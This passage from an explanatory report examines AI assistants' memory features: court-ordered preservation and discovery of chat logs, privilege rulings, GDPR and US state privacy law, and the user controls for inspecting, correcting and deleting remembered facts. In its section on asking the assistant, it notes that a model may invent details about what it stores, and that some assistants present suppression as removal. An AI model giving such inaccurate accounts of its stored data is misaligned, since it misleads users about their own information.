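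The duty lasted about four months. A *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed that October, ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except chats originating in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or Britain. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) adds that OpenAI must also keep preserving the output of certain accounts that the two sides agreed on. OpenAI may therefore still have a chat that someone in Ohio deleted in June 2025.

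The order's wording covers logs of output and doesn't mention memory, but those logs could still contain remembered facts that ChatGPT had repeated in its replies. For example, a log of Dana's interview chat would include the advice about breakfast and sertraline.

### Twenty million chats

Handing over users' chats intrudes on their privacy more than keeping them does. The news organisations asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. According to The Decoder, OpenAI estimated that it would take 12 weeks to prepare the smaller set and 36 weeks to prepare the larger one. OpenAI's expert, the computer scientist Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick, considered a sample of 20 million statistically valid.

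Sampling theory mostly supports him. If a small share p of all chats reproduces an article, a random sample of n chats will contain about np of them, and the margin of error, as a fraction of the estimate, is roughly

2 / √(np)

If the share were one in 10,000 (an invented figure), a sample of 20 million would contain about 2,000 such chats, with a margin of error of 4.5 percent. A sample of 120 million would cut the margin to 1.8 percent but expose six times as many private conversations. The Times also wanted to see trends over time, which gave it some reason to ask for the larger sample. Split over 24 months, the smaller sample would have only about 83 relevant chats a month and a monthly margin of error of 22 percent, compared with 9 percent for the larger one.

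The two sides agreed on a sample of 20 million chats. OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample, and in November 2025 Wang ordered it to remove identifying details and produce all 20 million. Stein later upheld her decision. According to a Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), OpenAI produced the chats in December 2025 but blacked out so much that the court reportedly called them unusable.

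Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting logs and hiding its ability to search them. They allege that the company had already collected some 78 million anonymised conversations for its own copyright checks. If so, OpenAI's argument that a search would intrude on users is somewhat weaker, although using chats internally is different from giving them to an opponent's lawyers.

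Heavy redaction is awkward for the plaintiffs, but protecting privacy may require it. Removing names alone would not have hidden the identity of the engineer in Berlin. The people whose chats were sampled were not parties to the case, and most of them probably don't know whether their chats were included.

### Police requests

Police usually want one person's records rather than a sample of everyone's. In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known federal warrant for an OpenAI user's data. US Department of Homeland Security investigators were pursuing the suspected administrator of a child-abuse website, who had told an undercover agent about prompts he had typed into ChatGPT. They asked OpenAI for his account details and other conversations. They seem to have identified him mainly from what he had told the agent, so the chats were additional evidence.

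OpenAI reported that in the second half of 2024 it received 71 government requests for user data and disclosed data from 132 accounts. Those numbers are tiny for a service of ChatGPT's size. They also predate the version of memory that draws on all past chats, so they are a poor guide to what police ask for now. A warrant for everything in an account would presumably cover the memory too, and an officer with limited time might well read the memory first.

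The companies can say, with some justification, that they must obey a valid warrant and that a judge has reviewed it. Few people would want OpenAI to refuse in a case like this one. The worry is requests made on weaker grounds, and the user may have no chance to object before the company complies.

### Whether a chat can be privileged

In many countries, a court cannot make people reveal what they told their lawyer in confidence. Two American rulings from February 2026 addressed whether a similar protection covers what people tell an AI assistant.

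In *United States v. Heppner*, a man facing fraud charges had used Claude to work through his possible defence and then given the results to his lawyers. Agents found the documents when they searched his property, so they didn't need to ask Anthropic for them. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could use them because Claude is not a lawyer, the man's lawyers had not told him to consult it, and he could not reasonably have expected confidentiality when Anthropic's privacy policy warned that the company might disclose data to the authorities. Stein likewise counted OpenAI's terms of service against its users, although few users read such documents.

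A magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. A woman representing herself in an employment case had used ChatGPT to prepare it, and her former employer sought the records. The judge refused the request, treating the records as work product, which is protected material that someone prepares for a lawsuit. In the judge's view, ChatGPT was a tool, and typing into it did not disclose the material to her opponent.

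The cases differ enough that both judges could be right, and neither ruling binds other courts. Both cases concerned chats and documents that the user had deliberately created. A memory note would be harder to protect as work product, because the assistant usually writes it without being asked and not for a lawsuit. If Dana asked ChatGPT about suing an employer and it saved "is considering a claim for unfair dismissal", her lawyer would have to argue that the note was part of preparing her case, even though she didn't write it.

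## What data-protection law requires

Data-protection law governs whether a company may keep a note about a user, for what purpose and for how long. It therefore affects what a court can later order the company to hand over, since the order can cover only notes the company holds. The GDPR covers any company that offers an assistant to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. The UK kept a very similar law after leaving the EU.

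Data-protection rules are easier to apply to an assistant's memory than to a model's weights. Loomba and Leong (2026) point out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that the company usually keeps saved information in storage it can search by person, much like a customer database. The usual duties on access, correction, deletion and security therefore apply to it.

Most of the duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For a personal ChatGPT or Claude account, that is the provider. When an employer supplies the assistant, the employer is normally the controller and the provider is its processor, which handles the data on the employer's instructions. The controller keeps its duties even when the software chooses which notes to store. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office says in *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a report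 on AI agents, that organisations remain responsible however autonomous the system is.

### Rules for a system that picks its own notes

Purpose limitation, one of the main principles in Article 5 of the GDPR, requires a controller to specify its purposes when it collects data and forbids it to reuse the data for incompatible purposes. People filling in a form can see what the company wants to know, whereas ChatGPT selects what to keep after the user has sent a message. OpenAI therefore has to define its purposes beforehand and build them into the software that writes and retrieves memories.

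The most detailed official advice on this comes from Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) calls for clear policies on what an agent may store for each use, with barriers between uses. For example, a password supplied for one task should not be available when a different task requires a login. This approach is similar to the purpose labels of the restricted-use view.

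Data minimisation limits data to what the purpose requires. The AEPD applies this to memory, which should hold only the minimum the agent needs to work. The limit covers information about the user and other people, including anything from which a profile could be inferred. The ICO says organisations should not give agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". This standard is awkward for background synthesis, which keeps details from old chats largely in case they are useful in a later one.

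The AEPD illustrates minimisation with a guest list. An agent that needs to know whether one employee is invited to an event could ask the organiser about that employee instead of downloading the whole list. Recording only what the task required might also have kept the drug out of Dana's note.

Personal data must also be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. The system wrongly infers that the user is no longer allergic, and the mistake affects every later recommendation. People who spoke to the ICO warned that a wrong fact in an agent's memory could affect many decisions. Background synthesis helps with accuracy by rewriting notes when circumstances change.

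Storage limitation requires the controller to delete or anonymise data once the purpose no longer needs it. The AEPD recommends strict deadlines that differ by category. Suppose each record mᵢ carries an expiry date e(mᵢ) as well as its permitted purposes P(mᵢ). At time t, the retrieval rule becomes

R(q, p, t) = the k records with the highest similarity(q, mᵢ), among those for which p is in P(mᵢ) and t is before e(mᵢ)

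A system that only did this would still break the rule, because the expired records would stay in the database, where a thief or a court could obtain them. The system has to delete the records when the deadline passes. The AEPD similarly distinguishes between switching storage off and merely telling the model to disregard what it has stored.

Article 25 requires controllers to build these principles into the product. By default, the product may process only the data needed for each specific purpose. The AEPD's suggestions include switching lasting memory off by default for some uses, expiring unused entries, and searching the memory for stray login details. Such a search might have caught the database password that Garimella found in a student's file.

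### What users can demand

Articles 15 to 17 and 20 give people rights over data about them. These rights vary somewhat with where a note came from.

| Right | A note repeating what Dana typed | A note the assistant inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | She can have a copy | She can have a copy |
| Correction (Article 16) | She can correct errors and outdated facts | She can correct facts, but an opinion is harder to prove wrong |
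| Erasure (Article 17) | Yes, for instance once the purpose no longer needs it | Yes, on the same grounds |
| Portability (Article 20) | She can take a machine-readable copy to another service | Probably not covered |

The right to data portability covers only data the person "provided", and only where the controller relies on consent or a contract to process it. In 2017 European regulators interpreted "provided" to include data observed while someone uses a service but to exclude what the company infers from it. Most of ChatGPT's notes fit neither category clearly, because the model rewords what the user said. A user moving from ChatGPT to Claude could argue that a paraphrase is still data she provided, and this seems the better reading.

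The right of access covers all the personal data a company holds about someone, subject to a few exceptions, so a memory summary that leaves out some of what ChatGPT can draw on would not fully answer an access request. The AEPD says that designers must plan for these rights from the start, and that the rights also cover the system's activity logs.

### Three possible legal bases

A controller also needs one of the legal grounds listed in Article 6. An assistant's provider could plausibly use three of them.

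The provider could ask for consent, which must be informed, specific and freely given. Users must give it through an action, such as ticking a box, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2019 that a pre-ticked box does not count. A provider that turns memory on by default therefore can't rely on consent.

A provider could argue that memory is necessary to perform its contract with the user. It could instead rely on its legitimate interests if it has a lawful aim, the processing is necessary for that aim, and the user's interests do not outweigh it. It would then have to respect the user's right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR.

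Both of these alternatives depend on the word "necessary", as does data minimisation.

### Is everything necessary for personalisation?

If a provider states its purpose as "personalising your experience", almost any fact about a person seems necessary, because it could improve some future answer. Fewer facts would seem necessary if the provider had to state a narrower purpose.

| What the assistant could store about Dana | "Personalise replies" | "Plan meals" | "Help with job applications" |
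|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers light dinners | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Has taken sertraline since March | Needed | Arguable | Not needed |
| Works in logistics | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Is applying for jobs | Needed | Not needed | Needed |

The argument for the broad reading is that someone who chooses an assistant that remembers has made memory part of the service. The 2019 guidelines of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, give this some support. According to the National Law Review, the guidelines say that personalising content may be necessary for a contract when it is an "intrinsic and expected" part of an online service. It doesn't qualify if its only purpose is to increase engagement, according to JD Supra.

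There is also a practical argument for broad access to data, which is that it can be hard to tell in advance which details will be useful. In OpenAI's example, when an underwater photographer mentioned a camera housing, nobody could have known that it would matter for a question about flash triggers. Some of the people the ICO consulted said that agents could do much less without broad access.

The Court of Justice took a stricter line in *Case C-252/21, Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* in July 2023. It held that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is "objectively indispensable" to a purpose integral to what the company has promised the user. Clifford Chance's *European Court of Justice in Facebook ruling clarifies interplay* (2023) explains that the Court thought personalised content was useful to Facebook's users but did not appear necessary, because Meta could offer an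 equivalent service without it. SCL's *CJEU rules that a national competition authority can find* notes that the Court left the final decision on necessity to the German court.

Lawyers have criticised that passage. National Law Review's *What kinds of processing are necessary* asks what could count as indispensable if personalisation on a social media service does not. It also argues that the passage seems to contradict the Court's own test, under which processing is necessary when no workable and less intrusive alternative exists.

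The Meta ruling makes it harder for assistant providers to argue that memory is necessary to perform their contract with users, because they already offer assistants without it. ChatGPT answered questions for more than a year before it had memory, and still does with memory switched off or in a temporary chat. OpenAI could reply that this is not an equivalent service for someone who wants continuity. That is fair for users who deliberately turned memory on, but then their consent is the natural legal basis, and the contract argument adds little.

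Whichever legal basis a provider chooses, "personalisation" is probably too vague to be a purpose. European regulators wrote in 2013 that a phrase such as "improving users' experience" would usually not be specific enough. But a strict standard is hard to meet, because the provider of a general assistant can't list in advance everything a user might ask for. A workable compromise might be a moderate number of purposes that users would recognise, such as food, work and travel, each with its own retention period.

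### What the Schrems ruling adds

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, sued Meta over its use of data about him from other companies' websites. According to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss legal site, Meta could track visits to political parties' sites and to sites for a gay audience. Schrems then received ads for an Austrian politician and ads aimed at gay men.

On 4 October 2024, the Court of Justice of the EU held in *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* that data minimisation forbids a platform from pooling and analysing all the personal data it holds to target advertisements without a time limit or any distinction between kinds of data. In *CJEU*, noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, describes the practice as treating everything as one big pool of data that Meta could use for advertising indefinitely.

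In reasoning that matters for memory, the Court treated indefinite storage for advertising as a disproportionate interference with users' rights. It left national courts to judge how long a company may reasonably keep data for that purpose. It repeated that a controller may not collect data in a general and indiscriminate way, and cited the rule on defaults in Article 25.

Minimisation is also separate from legal basis, so it still applies when a user consents to personalised advertising. OpenAI has said it would ask its European users for permission before letting ChatGPT's memory influence ads. If Dana agreed, OpenAI would still need to limit the age and kinds of memories it used for ads.

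It is less clear how far the ruling applies when an assistant uses memory only to answer its own user. A court weighing proportionality would presumably consider that a good answer about flash triggers serves the user, while advertising serves the company. But a store that has no time limit and treats diagnoses the same as dinner preferences has both features the Court objected to. A provider that sorted its notes by sensitivity and let them expire would be in a much stronger position. The Court does not appear to have ruled on an assistant's memory, so this is an argument by analogy.

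### Health, religion and other protected facts

Article 9 forbids processing special-category data unless one of its own exceptions applies. For a consumer assistant, the realistic exception is explicit consent. Neither a contract with the user nor a company's legitimate interests qualifies.

Dana's note almost certainly falls under this rule, because she told ChatGPT that she was taking sertraline, and the Court has treated less explicit information as health data. On the same day as the Schrems ruling, it decided a case about a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon. It held that customers' order details were health data even when the medicine needed no prescription and the customer was only probably the person who would take it.

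She typed this voluntarily when she asked for a week of dinners, but that is not explicit consent to a lasting record. Another exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public", which does not include a private chat. The Court also reads that exception narrowly. Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion, and the Court held that this did not allow Meta to process other data about his orientation for advertising.

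Anthropic's design seems to fit the law better than OpenAI's, because Claude leaves sensitive topics out of memory until the user switches them on, so the user at least has something to agree to. Whether switching them on amounts to explicit consent depends on what Anthropic tells users about the setting. The ICO thinks explicit consent will be hard to obtain for agents unless people have a genuine choice, for instance because the service also works properly without the sensitive data. OpenAI relies on training to keep sensitive details out of memory, but ChatGPT still kept most of the health details in Jarin and colleagues' test. Unless OpenAI has obtained explicit consent in some other way, storing such details looks like the hardest part of its practice to defend in Europe.

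Accidental collection of sensitive facts is a weaker defence for an assistant's memory than for web scraping, the bulk copying of web pages to train AI. A scraper copies pages without reading them first, whereas an assistant selects the sensitive fact and writes a sentence about it. The EDPB considered the defence for scraping in draft guidelines. Europrivacy (2026) reports that the EDPB thought an earlier ruling on search engines might allow it if the company takes steps to prevent the collection, but stressed that Article 9 has no general exemption.

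### Whether a guess is personal data

Much of what memory files contain is interpretation. In a 2017 case brought by Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant who wanted to see his script from an exam he had failed, the EU Court of Justice held that personal data includes opinions and assessments as long as they relate to the person. This covered both Nowak's answers and the examiner's comments. A note that a user "fears failure when making big decisions" is therefore personal data, whether the user said so or ChatGPT inferred it.

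The ruling also limits the right to correction. A candidate can't use it to change wrong answers after the exam, because the script accurately records what he knew at the time. By the same logic, a provider could defend a note that says a user "seemed anxious in May" as an accurate record of an impression, but a note that says the user "is an anxious person" would be harder to defend.

An earlier ruling, from 2014, points slightly the other way. Applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see the legal analysis in their files, and the Court held that the facts about them in the analysis were personal data but the analysis itself was not. A provider might cite this ruling to withhold the model's reasoning about what to save, but it would not justify withholding the saved note, which exists to describe the user.

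In 2022 the Court held that data which reveals a sensitive fact indirectly, through comparison or deduction, is special-category data. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which officials' declarations of interests were published online. A declaration that named someone's husband or partner could reveal their sexual orientation. The Court applied the same rule to browsing in the Meta case the following year. According to McDermott's *EU Top Court*, merely visiting a website linked to a sensitive category may be enough, even if the visitor types nothing. The rule applies whether or not the inference is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it.

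Taken literally, this could cover a large part of anyone's memory file. Requests for halal recipes suggest a religion, and questions about folic acid suggest a pregnancy. The Meta ruling goes further: if a company collects data as a single block and the sensitive items can't be separated from the rest at the time of collection, one sensitive item brings the whole block under Article 9. A prose profile that mixes Dana's job search with her medication looks more like such a block than a list of separate notes does, although a provider could argue that software can edit sensitive items out of a paragraph.

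Critics of the broad approach can reasonably say that a rule covering nearly everything gives companies little guidance. The rulings don't state how probable an inference must be. They also concern facts that someone published or a company collected, not a fact that a model can infer only by combining four harmless notes, as in the MemJoin tests. A provider could comply with Article 9 for each note and still store notes that together reveal a secret.

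### People who never used the assistant

If an engineer in Berlin tells ChatGPT that his wife Maria is pregnant, he discloses health data about her. Maria has the same rights over that information as he does, because one piece of information can relate to two people. The EU Court of Justice held in Nowak that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam answers were information about both the candidate and the examiner.

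The engineer has probably done nothing unlawful. The GDPR does not apply to individuals acting in a purely personal or household capacity, and talking about one's family surely qualifies. But the exemption does not cover a company that provides the means for such personal use, so OpenAI would need its own grounds for storing the note about Maria. It can hardly rely on her husband's consent, and it has no practical way to ask for hers. On a strict reading, a provider should not keep sensitive facts about third parties at all. The AEPD similarly advises that memory should hold as little as possible about them.

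Article 14 also requires a company to inform people when it gets their data from someone else. The duty doesn't apply where this would take disproportionate effort, which seems likely when the company knows only a first name. The EDPB's draft guidelines apply a similar approach to people whose details are scraped from web pages. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, companies may be excused from notifying each person but must still publish detailed notices, help people use their rights and let them opt out before collection. A provider could not easily offer Maria such an opt-out, because it would have to recognise her in other people's conversations.

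Maria's right of access also creates a conflict. To answer a request from her, OpenAI would have to search her husband's memory file and tell her what he had said. Access must not harm the rights of others, so the company could refuse at least part of the request. A refusal might frustrate Maria, but if a violent man made the same request, a full answer could endanger his wife by revealing what she had told ChatGPT about his violence.

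Notes about other people are common in the memory files that Garimella studied. The rulings on exams, pharmacies and social networks do not settle how data-protection law applies to such notes.

### Agents that people run themselves

Someone who runs OpenClaw on a home computer to manage her own diary is probably covered by the household exemption and so has no duties under the GDPR. The EU Court of Justice denied the exemption in 2003 to a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about her colleagues on a public web page, and in 2014 to a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street. An owner would very likely lose the exemption if her agent posted about other people online or kept notes on customers for a small business.

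Many self-hosted agents send their context window, which may include the owner's files, to a commercial model. The company that runs the model then has its own duties for the data it receives. The AEPD considers responsibility easiest to assign when an agent runs entirely locally. Its guidance is for organisations and does not cover domestic use, though the AEPD warns that legal duties may arise there too.

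Storing memory on the user's own machine puts it beyond the reach of an order addressed to OpenAI, but it usually also means that no company has to secure it, correct it or report a breach. The developers who publish the software normally don't receive the data, so it would be hard to treat them as controllers. When malware copied the OpenClaw user's memory files, that user was probably the person responsible for protecting them.

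### California and Maryland

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so users' rights vary by state. California's Consumer Privacy Act expressly counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them to build a profile of a consumer. Loomba and Leong therefore think the law can regulate what a system concludes about a user as much as what the user said. In 2022, the state's attorney general advised that a business must disclose such inferences when a consumer asks, including those it generated internally, but need not reveal how its algorithm works. A later amendment clarified that personal information can also exist inside an AI system able to output it.

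Californians can also correct inaccurate information. Their right to deletion is narrower because it covers only information the business collected "from" the consumer. It would cover Dana's remark about sertraline but might not cover a conclusion that she is prone to anxiety, since she never supplied it.

California also has its own minimisation rule. A business may collect, use, keep and share personal information only as reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which it collected the information, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context. Under the state's regulations, this depends on what an average consumer would expect, given their relationship with the business, the kind of information and how clearly the business explained its purposes. This gives providers more freedom than the Court of Justice does. A prominent notice that ChatGPT remembers past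 chats would count in OpenAI's favour, although users might still not expect a remark about their health in one chat to influence an advertisement.

Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act took effect in October 2025 and applies to data processing from April 2026. It limits companies to data necessary for a specific product or service the consumer requested, so they can't loosen the limit by announcing a broader purpose. For sensitive data, the standard rises to "strictly necessary", and the Act bans the sale of such data outright.

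Under the Maryland rule, whether personalisation justifies storing data depends on what the user requested. Dana requested a meal plan, which ChatGPT could write without saving anything. If she had asked it to remember her medication, or had switched on a feature for that purpose, the memory would be the service she requested. The law therefore seems to favour memory that users ask for over memory that starts automatically.

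Maryland's limit has a gap for ordinary data because it applies only to collection. A provider that has lawfully collected a chat could argue that writing a note from it collects nothing new. The argument would not work for sensitive data, because the rule for that data also covers processing.

### Regulators and reform in late 2026

The AEPD published its guidance in February 2026, and IAPP (2026) called the AEPD the first European authority to address AI agents in such detail. The ICO had published its report in January. According to Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026), one of the ICO's concerns was that personal-assistant agents concentrate information about people. Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* notes that this may make the agents more attractive to attackers. The ICO also planned to consult during 2026 on updated guidance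 about automated decisions.

Both documents are advice, not rulings on whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini complies with the law. The EDPB does not seem to have issued guidance on agents or their memory. In its annual report, the EDPB (2026) promised joint guidelines with the European Commission during the year on how the AI Act and data-protection law interact.

Regulators have acted against companies whose products remember people, but mostly over more basic failings. In 2025 Italy's regulator fined Luka, which makes the companion app Replika, €5 million for not identifying a legal basis for its data processing, providing an inadequate privacy notice and not checking users' ages. Oliveira and colleagues have reported their findings on trackers to the relevant European authorities, which could lead to cases about chat titles. A decision on how long an assistant may keep a note, or on which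 notes a company can justify keeping for "personalisation", would affect far more people.

The GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus. One of them would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that the same record could count as personal data for a company able to identify the individual but not for one that couldn't. This would have made little difference to OpenAI, which knows whose account a note belongs to, but it might have helped a tool developer or tracker that received notes without a name.

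The member states rejected that change. A compromise text in May had already deleted three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms (Truth on the Market, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026). On 21 October the governments agreed their negotiating position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position keeps the existing definition (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

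The governments' position does include an exemption for sensitive data in AI. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) says it covers both the development and the operation of AI systems, with safeguards that the governments added. The Commission's original draft would require a company to try to avoid sensitive data, remove any it found and, if removal was too difficult, keep the data out of the system's outputs. An exemption on those terms would suit stray medical details in a training set but would be little use for a memory note, which is meant to influence outputs.

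The European Parliament still has to settle its position before the two sides can negotiate. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analysed more than 1,000 amendments that MEPs had proposed. European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) mentions votes on two other simplification packages in late November but none on this one. In March, national leaders asked for agreement on all the packages by the end of 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026), but that now looks unlikely for the GDPR. Until the two sides agree, the existing text applies.

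The governments also want to make it easier for organisations to deal with "unfounded or excessive" requests from individuals, a less noticed proposal that could matter more for memory. The Commission's draft would have let a company refuse access requests made for purposes other than protecting the requester's data. Turki (2026), on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page, reported a trade-union institute's warning that the package would weaken workers' rights, and noted that Uber drivers had used access requests to defend their rights. Research on memory could also suffer, because ChatGPT's ordinary export now apparently leaves out memory entries, and a formal access request is one of the few ways left for volunteers to obtain them and give them to researchers.

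## Whether users can inspect and delete what is remembered

Someone who wonders what ChatGPT has stored about them will probably open the settings page long before considering a legal request, so the user-control view depends on what they can do there. Control is meaningful if the user can see everything the assistant holds about them, understand it, correct it, and delete it along with every copy derived from it.

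Deleting a remembered fact is harder than inspecting it because an assistant copies facts as it works. A remark in one chat can become a note, then a sentence in a summary, then part of a reply in a different chat.

### What the settings pages show

ChatGPT's memory summary doesn't show everything ChatGPT remembers, according to OpenAI. When OpenAI introduced the summary in June 2026, it offered users "the highlights" of what ChatGPT knows about them. OpenAI says on its help page that the summary may leave out minor details, details it considers "unsuitable for the summary", and details whose sources ChatGPT doesn't list one by one.

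The help page doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable. There could be a good reason to omit some details, such as keeping a diagnosis off a page that someone might read over the user's shoulder. But a diagnosis is also the kind of detail a user would most want to find. The "Sources" list under a reply doesn't make up for these omissions, since it appears only after ChatGPT has used a fact and may not include everything that shaped the reply.

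The summary is also harder to understand than the old list. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user describes having treated saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer" and calls the change very disruptive, though a forum thread can't show how many people share that complaint. A user who adds a line to a list can later check that it is still there, word for word, but a background process may have reworded or merged anything in the summary.

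Claude does better on both counts. Anthropic says that everything Claude remembers is listed under Topics, in files the user can open. No outside audit seems to have checked this. The list covers only memory, so Claude can still find a fact missing from it by searching old chats. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* points out that chat search has its own switch, which users should also check if they want Claude to see less of their history. When a search supplies a fact, Claude links to the original chat and offers to delete it.

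On workplace accounts, members can't view or delete their entries if the organisation's owner turns memory off. The entries stay in storage, and Claude can use them again if the owner turns memory back on. In August, Anthropic said on its help page that turning memory off immediately and permanently deleted everyone's entries, so an employee who read the page then would now be wrong about what happens to their data.

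Google offers broadly similar controls for Gemini. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that users can switch memory off, start temporary chats, and inspect or remove what Gemini has retained. Gemini can also draw on a user's email, files, calendar, photos, contacts and location, and on inferences that combine them. A page that showed everything Gemini could use would have to cover much of the user's Google account.

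### Asking the assistant what it knows

OpenAI advises users to "just chat with the model" about anything the summary leaves out. Newspapers give similar advice, including The Star in *4 prompts that can tell you what chatbots really know about you* (2026). Asking is easy, and the answers can be startling, but a reassuring answer is weak evidence of what is stored.

When a user asks what an assistant remembers, the model can report only what is in its context window. If the application doesn't retrieve a stored record, the model can't mention it, and a reply such as "that's all I have" is a guess about a database the model can't access. The model may also invent details. If a user has told ChatGPT not to mention something, its absence from the answer doesn't show that it was deleted.

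*MemAudit* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information a memory system can store without retrieving it. The researchers invented 50 users, each with 31 hidden facts, such as a skill, a past event or a liking for blunt feedback. A program played each user and asked an assistant for help with tasks that could reveal the facts without stating them. The researchers then had a model reconstruct each fact, first from everything the system had stored and then from the five records its search returned. Another model graded the results.

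The table counts facts that scored at least 0.75 out of 1, out of a possible 1,550.

| Memory system | Recovered from the full store | Recovered through search | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 950 | 769 | 81% |
| Unedited chats | 982 | 682 | 69% |
| Mem0 | 961 | 628 | 65% |

Suppose Dana deletes the note about her sertraline and thinks there is an even chance that a copy survives. She asks the assistant what medicines she takes, and it doesn't name any. If its search missed surviving copies 35 percent of the time, roughly as Mem0's did, the chance that a copy still exists is

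(0.5 × 0.35) / (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.26

The answer has lowered the chance that a copy still exists from 50 to 26 percent, which is useful but far from proof that the fact is gone. With A-Mem's figures, the chance would be about 16 percent. But if the assistant named sertraline in a new chat, Dana could be almost sure that a copy existed, because the assistant would be unlikely to guess the drug. Asking can therefore show that a fact is still stored much more convincingly than it can show that the fact is gone.

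These were research systems with invented users, and ChatGPT may retrieve memories differently. The benchmark also used one fixed query per fact, whereas a persistent user could rephrase the question. But search did worst on past events, which people might particularly want to check. With five records, the average score was only 0.24 to 0.35 for past events, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for preferences about how the assistant should help. Part of that gap comes from strict grading, since an event often got full credit only if the reconstruction also included its consequences.

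A full store can be too long to search reliably. A fourth system, Mem-T, wrote an average of 471 records per user, nearly half a million characters in all. This was too much for the model reading it, and the score from the full store fell to 0.13. A person given such a complete file might also fail to find the record that mattered.

### Correcting a fact

ChatGPT users can type a correction into the summary, and Claude users can edit the topic file. Anthropic says one fix on Claude applies to every later conversation. This works as long as the mistake is stored in one place.

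*Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) describes how a mistake can outlast its correction. In one test, an agent was asked what the user's surname had been before a name change. The right answer was Johnson, but the agent had once answered "20", and its memory had since gained several records repeating that answer. After 30 further sessions, all five records its search returned repeated the mistake and none contained the correction, so the agent answered "20" again.

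Retrieval by similarity makes this worse. The repeats contained the wording of the question, so they were very close to it in meaning and took all five places. This is one example from a research system, but the same could happen wherever an assistant saves notes about its own answers.

MEMPROBE, a test from *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026), could help check corrections. Its questions cover a fact's current value, its previous value, whether it changed, and the order of events. If a user leaves logistics for teaching and updates her profile, a correct answer about her current job shows only that the assistant used the new record. A question about her previous job would show whether the old record is still available. Keeping the old record may be fine after a correction, but it would be a failure if she had asked for it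 to be deleted.

ChatGPT also has a "Don't mention this again" option. OpenAI says it reduces future references to the information but leaves the original chat, file or email in place. The option therefore suppresses information without correcting or deleting it, and Bogen's team found that some assistants present such suppression as removal. OpenAI's help page explains the difference, but someone who sees only the button might not know this.

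### Deleting one fact

Suppose Dana wants to delete every mention of sertraline from ChatGPT. The drug is mentioned in the April chat, the saved note, the summary and the May chat, where ChatGPT repeated it in its advice about breakfast. There may be other copies she can't see.

| Copy | How it can be removed | Period stated on OpenAI's memory page |
|---|---|---|
| April chat about dinners | Dana deletes the chat | None |
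| Saved note | Dana deletes the note | Logs of deleted notes may remain for up to 30 days |
| Sentence in the summary | Dana deletes it, or turns off "Reference chat history" | Within 30 days of turning the setting off |
| May chat about the interview | Dana deletes that chat too | None |
| Any embeddings of these texts | OpenAI deletes them | None |
| Details sent to an outside tool | Dana asks the company that runs the tool | None |
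| Backups | OpenAI deletes or overwrites them | None |
| Copies kept under a court order | OpenAI deletes them once the order allows | None |

Dana has to remove the first four copies separately. Deleting a chat may not delete a note made from it, and deleting the note doesn't delete the chat. OpenAI tells users to delete both, then check archived chats, files in their library and connected apps. The May chat would be easy to miss, because Dana never mentioned the drug in it.

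If a user deletes a memory but misses one copy, the memory could come back. OpenAI warns that if someone turns memory off and later turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats still in their history. If Dana removed the sentence from her summary but kept the April chat, the background process could presumably write it again.

In Jarin and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT could still repeat most of the invented users' details after the researchers had deleted the conversations, which supports the warning about chats. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Memory Dreaming Update* (2026) reports that deleting a conversation leaves the synthesised memory intact. OpenAI makes the narrower claim that a separate saved memory may survive, and doesn't say how quickly the new summary drops a fact once the chat behind it is gone.

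Claude's redesign made its memory easier to read but made deletion less automatic. Under the old design, a daily process kept the summary in step with the surviving chats, and Anthropic said deleted conversations dropped out of it within 24 hours. The new topic files are written during a chat and stay until someone removes them, even if the user deletes that chat. Someone in Dana's position can still remove every saved sensitive item in one step by turning off the setting for sensitive topics.

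Xu and colleagues note that Gemini users who want to remove a fact that came from a connected app may have to both delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app, because either one can keep supplying the information.

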